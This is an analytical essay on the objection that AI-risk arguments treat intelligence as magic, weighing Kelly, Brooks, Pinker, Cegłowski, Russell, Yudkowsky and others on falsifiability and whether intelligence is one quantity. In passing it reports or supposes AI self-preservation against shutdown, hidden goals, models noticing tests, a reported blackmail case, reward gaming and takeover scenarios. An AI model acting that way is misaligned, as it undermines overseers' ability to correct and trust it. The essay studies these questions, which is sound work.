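# The objection that AI risk arguments treat intelligence as magic

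## The superintelligence argument and the charge that it relies on magic

Some researchers argue that AI could become far more capable than people at almost everything, and that such a machine could take over the world or kill everyone in it. A common reply from sceptics, the magic objection, is that this argument treats intelligence as a kind of magic, a power with no limits that nobody has to explain. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made an early version of the objection in 2008. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker made it in the 2010s, and new versions appeared in 2025 and 2026. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who takes the risk seriously, lists "magical thinking" among sceptics' names for such concerns, along with "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies".

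### What the argument claims

Writers on AI risk use "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the ability to solve many different kinds of problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about advanced AI, explains the reasoning most clearly in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Humans can make submarines, particle accelerators and drugs, while mice cannot. Yet the human brain did not evolve for any of these tasks, and it has no separate module for marine engineering or biochemistry, so whatever separates people from mice must be fairly general. MIRI also counts much more than book learning as intelligence, including both designing a rifle and aiming it.

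Other people define intelligence by its results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined it in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that his definition was really a definition of power. If intelligence includes getting what you want, then a superintelligence is powerful by definition, and nobody has to show that good thinking leads to power. MIRI's narrower meaning leaves that question open, so it is the better one to use in this debate.

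The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain that matters. This definition excludes chess programs, which beat people in only one domain, but it doesn't require unlimited ability.

The usual account of how a machine might become superintelligent dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". MIRI gives a reason to expect it from computers and not from people. Someone who discovers a better way to build neurons probably can't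 use it on their own brain, but a program that finds a faster way to do its own calculations can patch itself, restart and continue at the higher speed.

None of this guarantees an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first redesign improves a machine by one unit, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machine would keep improving forever, but its total gain would never reach two units. For an explosion, the machine's skill has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. A 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes.

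### Cegłowski's six premises

One of the fairest short statements of the whole argument comes from a talk meant to demolish it. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, spoke in Zagreb in October 2016 and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Bostrom's case, he thinks, needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so thinking is possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, however complicated. With enough knowledge and the right technology, people could copy its structure and reproduce its behaviour in electronics.
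3. Many other kinds of mind are possible. Human intelligence is an accident of evolutionary history, and no law of physics caps intelligence at our level.
4. Computers still have plenty of room to get smaller and faster before they reach physical limits.
5. An artificial mind would work on the timescale of electronics, in microseconds, where brains take hours. It could also move into a redesigned version of itself without going through school again.
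6. Whatever else an AI wanted, it would want to improve itself, and it would do so over and over.

If all six premises are true, an intelligence explosion follows. Once a computer reaches the human level, it no longer needs people to design its successors, so it improves at electronic speed until it hits some natural limit, perhaps many times above human intelligence. In Cegłowski's telling, it then understands our emotions well enough to persuade us to give it access to factories, custom DNA or the internet, and after that humanity is doomed.

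Cegłowski accepts part of this. On the third premise, he compares intelligence to speed. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but people later built motorcycles, which evolution had no direct way to produce. He expects that intelligence has some natural limit but sees no reason to assume that humans are near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer. Brooks (2017) also grants that human-like AI is possible in principle, and says he would never have started working on AI if he thought otherwise. So these critics' objections do not depend on the human brain being the best that physics allows.

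The first five premises are about whether a very smart and very fast machine could exist, and the sixth is about whether it would make itself smarter. But no premise covers whether being smarter would let it beat everyone else. That claim appears only in the conclusion, with the factories and the DNA, which is where many sceptics start to suspect magic.

### Three charges under one word

According to the magic objection, roughly, when people are asked how a superintelligence would cure cancer, escape a locked-down computer or defeat an army, they always answer that it would be smart enough to find a way. This explains nothing, the objection goes, because it treats intelligence as an ability that can do anything. Real abilities work through particular mechanisms, use resources and are no good for some tasks. Until someone works out the mechanisms, resources and limits of intelligence, the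 machine in the story is a genie, a comparison Cegłowski himself makes.

The scenarios described by people worried about AI do invite this reaction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker heads this part of his essay "Really? Really?" According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. A reader can share Pinker's disbelief, but disbelief is not an argument. A sceptic has to say what is wrong with the story, and sceptics identify different flaws.

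Some critics object that claims about superintelligence are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. This objection holds only if nothing anyone could observe before such a machine exists would change how likely it is to have the predicted powers.

Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so minds can't all be ranked from less to more intelligent. This objection succeeds only if no machine could be better than people at nearly all the abilities that matter at the same time. The fact that there are many abilities doesn't rule out such a machine, just as one decathlete can beat another in all ten events even though athleticism is not a single quantity.

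Another objection is that thinking alone does not get things done. Experiments take time, someone has to build the factories, and other people have to cooperate. This objection succeeds only if such constraints are tight enough to stop even a much better thinker from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. Showing that limits exist is not enough, because Cegłowski's version of the superintelligence argument already allows for one.

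All of these are separate from whether an AI would want power or anything else bad for people, though the same essays often discuss that too.

### Which texts make which charge

Kelly's *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium in 2008, is the purest statement of the limits charge. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He allows there that machines smarter than us are probably possible, but by 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium, he had decided that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Brooks's essay on mistaken AI predictions, published the same year, has a section titled "Imagining Magic". Pinker argued against treating intelligence as a boundless power in a passage of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and returned to the subject in a 2019 essay.

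The newer texts are more varied. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three critics work at Mechanize, an AI company, and their complaint that claims can't be tested is mostly about the book's predictions of AI motives. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Patel's essay is mainly about the limits of intelligence. He argues that power comes from having the trust and authority to get lots of people to work with you, and that physicists do not run the world. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls self-improving AI a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people skip the technical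 details.

Pinker's 2026 essay grew out of a quarrel with Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker then wrote at much greater length. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) credits Pinker with two lines that bear on the charge of magic: that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir, and that estimates of the odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points".

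| Text | Untestability | Scale | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, *Thinkism*, 2008 | No | No | Yes |
| Cegłowski, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kelly, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, 2017 | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Brooks, section on magic, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now*, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
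| Patel, 2026 | No | In part | Yes |
| Newport, 2026 | In part | No | No |
| Pinker, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026 | In part | In part | Yes |

Some of these are judgement calls. Kelly's 2017 essay counts only in part as an untestability charge because his complaint is that the evidence is missing. He calls superhuman AI a religious idea, but he also allows that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence and prove him wrong. A claim that evidence could settle is testable, even if nobody has the evidence yet. Newport's complaint is close to a charge of untestability but not quite the same. He objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but people have made correct predictions about machines before knowing how to build them.

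Most of these writers make more than one charge, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Cegłowski, for example, argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and that an AI sitting on a server would have the same problem with us. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put the cat in the carrier. That is a good answer to the objection that an AI without a body couldn't act on the physical world, but it doesn't address Cegłowski's doubt that intelligence is "a quantity that can be maximized", or his complaint that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" with current technology.

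*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a post answering a commenter on Alexander's blog, takes a similar approach. It grants that no amount of intelligence overrides the laws of physics, but points out that some humans already do things that look like magic. Trevor Rainbolt, for example, correctly guessed that a photo of plain blue sky came from Indonesia. This is a fair reply to the limits charge, as far as it goes, since the limits may be further out than most people assume. But guessing where a photo comes from does not require building anything or persuading anyone, and Rainbolt's gift is narrow, which if anything supports the scale charge.

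The charges can also conflict with each other. Brooks writes that arguments about magical technology can never be refuted, but also that nothing in the universe is without limit. If known limits count against a claim, the claim can be refuted. Kelly's 2017 argument has a related problem. He calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, then asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, which makes sense only if there is a scale with a top. He recognizes the difficulty but sets it aside.

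A careful sceptic can reconcile these charges by treating them as fallback positions: even if intelligence is a single quantity, there are limits to what it can achieve, and even if people can test the claims, the claims fail. But then each charge needs its own evidence. The untestability charge depends on what proponents predicted in advance and what they would accept as a failure. The scale charge depends on whether machines that are good at some tasks turn out to be good at the rest, and the limits charge depends on how far anyone, human or machine, has got by thinking with few new experiments.

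## The charge that claims about superintelligence cannot be tested

Brooks published his essay on mistaken AI predictions on his blog in September 2017, and *MIT Technology Review* ran a shorter version that October. He wanted to explain why people get this subject so wrong, having just seen a news story about robots taking half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. A graphic in the story seemed to show the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000, but by Brooks's count no robots were doing that work at the time.

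Brooks sorts the predictions into four kinds. The first concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that get around in the world much as people and animals do. The second concerns the Singularity, which is roughly another name for the intelligence explosion. The third concerns machines that are superhumanly good at getting things done but don't share human values, and the fourth concerns machines that come to dislike people and destroy them. He then lists seven errors behind the predictions, such as mistaking a machine's performance at one task for general competence. He calls the second error "imagining magic" and finds it in every kind of prediction except the first.

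### Newton and the iPhone

The argument starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, today. Someone hands him an iPhone, plays him a film of the English countryside and some church music he knows, and then opens his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, which he can enlarge with his fingers. Brooks doubts that Newton, who had invented calculus and explained gravity, could give even the barest outline of how the phone works.

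Newton then learns that the phone is also a lamp, a camera, a mirror and a very fast calculator. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that it also lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. Newton might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he knew nothing about electricity or charging. Since it makes light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that people who don't understand a device don't know its limits. He goes further and says that once a technology is this far beyond us, anything we say about it is "no longer falsifiable, because it is magic".

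Brooks says he runs into this regularly when he debates whether people should fear advanced AI. His opponents tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies, "That is not an argument." He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody knows its properties, and people soon talk about it as if it had no limits.

### What makes a claim falsifiable

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a certain amount, so the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have proved him wrong. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to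 save one, so the theory gave no reason to expect one rather than the other.

One failed prediction is rarely enough to reject a theory, because every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, the background facts that people take for granted when they apply the theory. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied. Astronomers kept the laws but dropped the assumption that they knew about all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also didn't fit the laws, they proposed another planet, called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Proposing a hidden planet was reasonable both times, because astronomers could check the idea by looking in a particular part of the sky. Changing an assumption to save a theory is suspect when there is no way to test the change.

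A claim is untestable if it names no result that anyone could observe, and people can make such claims about everyday objects as easily as about a superintelligence. By this standard, the last step of Brooks's argument doesn't work, because every guess he imagines Newton making about the phone is easy to test. Newton could hold the phone against a lump of lead to see whether it turned to gold, or leave the phone switched on and see the screen go dark within a day or two. He could refute these guesses without knowing how the phone works.

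Nobody can examine a superintelligence the way Newton can examine the phone in his hand, but that is a problem for any prediction about a machine that doesn't exist yet, including the ones Brooks makes. He writes that no program could ever be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without also understanding the trouble it was causing people. He can't know this if the properties of such machines are "completely unknown", as he says later in the same essay.

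The example also gives no reason to expect little from AI. Newton overrates the phone when he thinks it will run forever, and he underrates it when he fails to guess that it can make calls. Brooks makes a similar point under his first error, where he cites Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He thinks people are most likely underestimating AI in the long run. Someone who believed the whole essay should therefore be very unsure what advanced AI could eventually do, rather than confident that it couldn't do much.

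I think Brooks is still right about one style of argument. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responds to the common suggestion that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. He says a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. But the same reply works against any safeguard anyone could propose.

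To make the claim testable, Russell would have to specify the machine, the safeguard and the expected result. Researchers could, for example, give an AI agent a long task, tell it that they will shut it down halfway through, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown.

People can test many claims about the power of AI by stating them one ability at a time. Brooks gave a good example in his essay when he wrote that no program of the time could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Anyone can run that test, and programs now pass it.

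### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge more bluntly in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He called the fear of killer AI "non-scientific" and asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know we were entering a danger zone, and complained that the only answer he hears is that he can't prove it won't happen.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Andreessen's reasoning as a series of premises. The first is that claims without testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability are religious speculation, not science. The second is that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfalsifiable. The whole case depends on this second premise, but the paper marks it as implicit. Andreessen asks what would falsify the hypothesis, finds no satisfactory answer, and doesn't pursue the question. A further premise is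 that the feared machines are contradictory, since they are clever enough to destroy the world and yet a bug or a blindly followed rule can derail them. This is a separate objection, because a story that contradicts itself can be shown to be false without an experiment.

His question about the danger zone is the most useful part, because people who worry about AI could answer it. They could list what they expect to see in the next few years if they are right, and what would reassure them.

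Barnett and two colleagues make the same demand of Yudkowsky and Soares in much more detail. They summarise the book as arguing that AIs built with anything like today's training methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critics ask for predictions about systems that already exist, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a murderous superintelligence. They call a theory of how training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligences.

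Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and they say this is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, and that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real goals, because its makers kept training it until it acted friendly.

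The critics argue that this reply would justify any suspicion about anyone. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie comparison is a little unfair, because we know a lot about why people bake for each other, and nobody adjusted the coworker's brain to make them bake. Training does make friendly behaviour weaker evidence of friendliness in an AI than in a person, but weak evidence of friendliness isn't evidence of hostility. If chatbots' behaviour is a poor guide to what future AIs will want, that is a reason to be unsure, yet Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours.

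Hidden goals play the same role in this argument as the hidden planets did in astronomy, so it matters whether researchers can look for them. In principle, they could learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or convince a model that a takeover would succeed and watch what it does. S.K., a commenter who answered the essay line by line, is pessimistic about such tests. S.K. argues that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying now, and that the best models probably notice when someone is testing them. Both points are plausible, but each takes away a way to test the claim, which is what Barnett and colleagues are complaining about.

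S.K. has a better answer to the question of whether the drives are human. One version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. It is hard to see which human drive would explain this. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, given what the Nazis did with theirs. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons, so the "alien" part is a distraction. That may be right, but as another reader pointed out, it is no longer the book's argument.

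The essay says both that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested and that the evidence "effectively shows the opposite conclusion". These claims conflict, because if evidence can count against a theory, the theory can be tested. On a charitable reading, the essay means that the theory made predictions, the predictions failed, and its defenders then reinterpreted it until it fitted any evidence. That would be damning if true, but testing that charge requires checking what the defenders wrote before the evidence came in.

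This essay and Brooks's also do not support the same conclusion, because Brooks disputes claims about AI power, not AI motives. Barnett and colleagues concede a lot about power. They expect AIs to move along a continuum from powerless agents to ones that could easily take over the world. They also say that enough generations of genetic engineering would produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, though Brooks would presumably ask how they would do it.

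Newport's September 2026 essay came the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. Others soon backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Newport answers that nobody knows whether superintelligence is even possible, and that if it is, it will take many key innovations, because making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He doesn't call the warnings unfalsifiable, and they aren't entirely, since Christiano's comes with a rough deadline. Newport's own claim that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligence is also testable, since either company could refute it by creating one.

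A reader had already pressed Newport on this under an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. The reader, who researches the safety of superintelligence and shares Newport's doubts about language models, asked him to say plainly whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible, like time travel. The reader saw no reason to stop talking about superintelligence if Newport only thinks it is some way off or needs a different method.

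### The comparison with religion

Critics who think that nobody can test these claims often go on to compare them to religion. Brooks writes "Techno religion!" of people who hope to upload their minds into a computer and live forever without having to believe in a supernatural God. He also mocks the followers of an unnamed Singularity prophet who expect salvation in 2029, "as it has been written". In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski describes belief in the Singularity as a religion for people who would rather build God than start out believing in him. Kelly, in his 2017 essay on The Technium, says that the idea of a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence, which makes it "more akin to a religious belief". He compares those who expect it with the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members waited for the return of the planes that had brought goods during the Second World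 War. Andreessen goes furthest, copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of society, and inserting AI into it in square brackets.

Barnett and colleagues use "theological" more carefully, to describe a method that uses long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, tells its story through parables, and ends in either salvation or extinction. They don't use the word to mean wrong, and say that belief in a flat Earth isn't theological because it starts from things people observe and misinterpret. Readers can check their description of the method against the book, unlike claims about what its fans secretly long for.

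MIRI replied to Cegłowski that human psychology provides little evidence about the outside world. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. To bet well, they needed to look at the physics and engineering. This seems right, though psychology still matters to people who can't judge the engineering. Someone who worries about AI mainly because clever people in San Francisco do has good reason to ask how those people came to worry about it.

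The comparison is also too easy to make. Andreessen's essay opens with the "good news" that AI may save the world and calls spreading AI a moral obligation, so his own views would fit between the square brackets too. The prophet who names 2029 has made a testable prediction, because others can check whether he was wrong once that date arrives.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, now on the website Read the Sequences, addressed part of Brooks's complaint nine years before Brooks made it. Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, or those of a weaker grandmaster he calls Mr. G. If asked to guess either player's next move, he could only pick whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. He then asks what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is better.

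Yudkowsky answers that he expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won. This prediction allows a vast number of possible positions, but it also rules out a vast number, and it is wrong if Mr. G wins. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without knowing which way the friend will turn at any junction.

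This is a good answer to the charge that a claim about a superintelligence is empty unless it comes with a detailed plan. People often predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, and some of these predictions are very reliable. But that doesn't show that the prediction that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is reliable. Kasparov had a long record of beating grandmasters, in a game with fixed rules where both sides start with the same pieces. No machine has a record of contests with humanity, and such a contest would have no agreed rules or starting position. Russell compares switching off a superintelligence with trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "putting stones on the right squares", but we know AlphaGo is hard to beat because it has played people and won.

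Yudkowsky also says that to predict where his friend's car will end up, he has to know that the friend wants to get him to the airport, plans well enough to do so, and knows the city. The first requirement is hard to meet with a superintelligence. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". If we can't know what a superintelligence wants, it is unclear how we can predict what its actions will lead to.

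The usual answer is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so we don't need to know the final goal. Russell argues that a machine will try to preserve itself whatever objective people give it, since it can't achieve much once it is switched off. That would restore the prediction, at least in part. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can still expect a stop for petrol on a long enough trip. But the prediction then depends on a general claim about how goal-directed machines behave. Researchers can test this claim on weaker machines, and it may hold for some designs and not for others.

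### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the risk argument often reply that nobody has tested the claim that a superintelligence would be harmless, either. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so years that pass safely without a superintelligence don't count against it. The only direct test of either claim is to build one, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the test.

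One catastrophe would refute the claim that no superintelligence will ever harm us, while no number of safe years would refute the claim that one eventually will. The optimist therefore has the better theory by Popper's standard, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. For example, "no large asteroid will ever hit the Earth again" is more falsifiable than "one eventually will", but it is much less likely to be true.

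Probabilities are more useful here than a strict test of falsifiability. Suppose you give equal credence to two forecasts, one that puts the chance of losing control of AI within three years at 50%, and one that puts it at 1%. If three years pass without such a loss, your credence in the pessimistic forecast should fall from 50% to about 34%. If that forecast had been 99%, your credence in it should fall to 1%. So people who make confident predictions with deadlines run a much greater risk of being proved wrong than people who only say that something might happen one day.

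Evidence can distinguish between two theories only where their predictions differ. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the 2025 essay, one reader objected to crediting MIRI or Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI systems would game their instructions. Researchers had already seen this happen. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted more behaviour like this, whether or not they expected doom.

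Another reader of that essay rejected the demand for data altogether, writing that if someone argues that a future machine logically implies certain risks, it is "silly" to respond that there is no empirical evidence. This is half right, because a valid argument does give people a reason to believe its conclusion, but only to the extent that they believe its premises. Premises about how training shapes a machine's goals are empirical claims.

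Russell puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. In his 2019 article he says that they "have failed to explain" why superintelligent AI will necessarily remain under human control, and haven't even tried to explain why nobody will ever build it. He quotes an AI100 report which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, and asks what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a strong reply to people who say that superintelligence is impossible. But he asks too much of sceptics who think only that humans will probably keep control, since they don't have to show that AI will necessarily remain under it.

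Four years later, he shifted the burden of proof to developers. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that they should have to demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. This requirement doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence, just as a drug company has to run trials even if nobody has any reason to think its drug is poisonous. Russell admits that "safe" is too vague to enforce, so he suggests starting with particular things that a system must not do, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, which an inspector could at least check for.

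How much evidence to demand also depends on what people propose to do about the risk. MIRI argues for starting safety research early, on the grounds that little is lost if the problem turns out to be easy. Andreessen is responding to proposals that range from banning AI development to military airstrikes on data centres. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before bombing a data centre than before funding research.

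Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the larger claim easier to test by dividing a possible catastrophe into stages. Something an AI does has to have serious effects in the real world, the effects have to spread, attempts to stop them have to fail, and then humanity has to be unable to recover. Evidence for one stage doesn't carry over to the next, so each needs its own. For example, an AI's excellent performance on a reasoning test is evidence about its abilities, but not about whether people scattered across every continent could survive its use of those abilities.

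## The charge that intelligence is not a single quantity

A high score on a reasoning test may be poor evidence even about an AI's other abilities. People tend to treat it as good evidence because they hold the scalar view, which is that intelligence is a single quantity that every mind has more or less of. Kelly attacks this view in his 2017 essay on The Technium. The first two of his five "heresies" are that intelligence has many dimensions, and that humans don't have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either.

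### No ladder of minds

Kelly starts with a graph from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on which a single line rises from small animals to geniuses. He says this treats intelligence like loudness, which makes it easy to imagine turning it up past the human level. He thinks the graph repeats the old mistake of picturing evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis that shows life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and all living species around the rim. Humans are on the rim with cockroaches, clams and bacteria, and every species there has an equally long line of ancestors.

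Kelly then imagines trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that would rank them, though there are plenty of measurements for particular kinds of thinking. By his account, a squirrel remembers for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns. He gives no source for this, but any animal skill that people lack would support his argument equally well. Calculators and search engines also beat us at some things already. He expects future AIs to beat us at many more, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

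The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Falcons are much faster than barnacles, even though both have equally long lines of ancestors. The squirrel is a better argument, because it shows that a mind can be worse than ours at almost everything and still be better at something.

Kelly defends his second heresy by arguing that human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so it is in a corner of the space of all possible minds, not at the centre. A mind that did everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none, because he thinks "you cannot optimize every dimension" of anything made or born. He points out that after 200 years of industry, some machines outrun us and others outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

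This rule holds for two designs with the same resources. A cheap sports car and a cheap van will each beat the other at something, but an expensive car can be faster, safer and roomier than either. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses millions of times as much. More power doesn't guarantee more ability, but a machine and a brain clearly don't have the same resources. A general-purpose machine could lose at every job to a machine of the same size specialised for that job, and still beat people at all of them.

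In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a set of modules that each hold knowledge about how to pursue some goal in some domain. He rejects the view that it is a "boundless continuum of potency", a potion that animals have a little of, humans more, and future computers more still. People have gadgets for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children. A computer might have one for recognising faces, none for charming mates, and others for problems people can't solve, such as simulating the climate. Since each problem needs its own knowledge, Pinker thinks it is nonsensical to ask when an AI will exceed human-level intelligence, and he doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea.

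MIRI's point about submarines is a problem for Pinker's account. None of our ancestors needed a mental gadget for particle physics, but people learned particle physics anyway, so at least some of the gadgets must be useful for much more than the jobs they evolved to do. And even if Pinker is right about how minds work, one mind can have a better version of every gadget in another.

### Comparing minds with many abilities

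It helps to write a mind down as a list of scores, one for each ability. Mind A dominates mind B if A scores at least as high as B on every ability and higher on at least one. If A wins somewhere and B wins somewhere else, neither dominates, and the two are incomparable. Here are three invented minds with scores out of ten:

| Mind | Recall | Arithmetic | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
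| A | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

C dominates A because it is better at everything. It also dominates B, because it ties on recall and arithmetic and is better at persuasion and planning. But A and B are incomparable, since B is better at recall and arithmetic while A is better at persuasion and planning. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial ordering. Ordinary numbers have a total ordering, meaning that of any two different numbers, one is larger. If "smarter than" means dominance, it ranks only some pairs of minds.

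Someone who wants to rank every pair can take a weighted average of the scores, using weights that reflect how much each ability matters and add up to one. If all four abilities count equally, A gets 4.75, B gets 6.5 and C gets 8.5, so B is smarter than A. If persuasion and planning count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, A gets 5.5, B gets 4.7 and C gets 7.9, so A is now smarter than B, even though neither one's abilities have changed.

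C comes first both times because a mind that dominates another gets the higher average under every set of positive weights. When neither mind dominates, either can come out ahead, since someone can put nearly all the weight on an ability where it is stronger. Dominance is therefore the only part of the ranking that doesn't depend on opinions about which abilities matter.

Kelly's argument supports the claim that the question of which of two minds is smarter often has no answer, but not that it never has one. He says that squirrels exceed humans at one type of cognition, and if it makes sense to be better at one type, it makes sense to be better at all of them. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply to Kelly on a Princeton University blog, uses the example of playing center field in baseball. The position takes running, throwing, hitting and several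 other skills, and every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. One reader objected that everyone knows the component skills of center field, while nobody has such a list for intelligence. This is a fair worry about how to check whether a machine exceeds humans at every skill, but it doesn't make the idea meaningless.

The superintelligence argument also doesn't need complete dominance. Suppose a fourth mind, D, has C's scores except for a 3 in recall. A beats D at recall, so neither dominates the other. But for A to get the higher average, recall has to count for more than half of the total and, if the other three abilities count equally, more than ten times as much as each of them. Few people would pick those weights. Bostrom's definition, in the wording that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, covers only "virtually all domains of interest", so a mind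 like D could qualify. The words "of interest" also allow the definition to exclude skills involving acorns.

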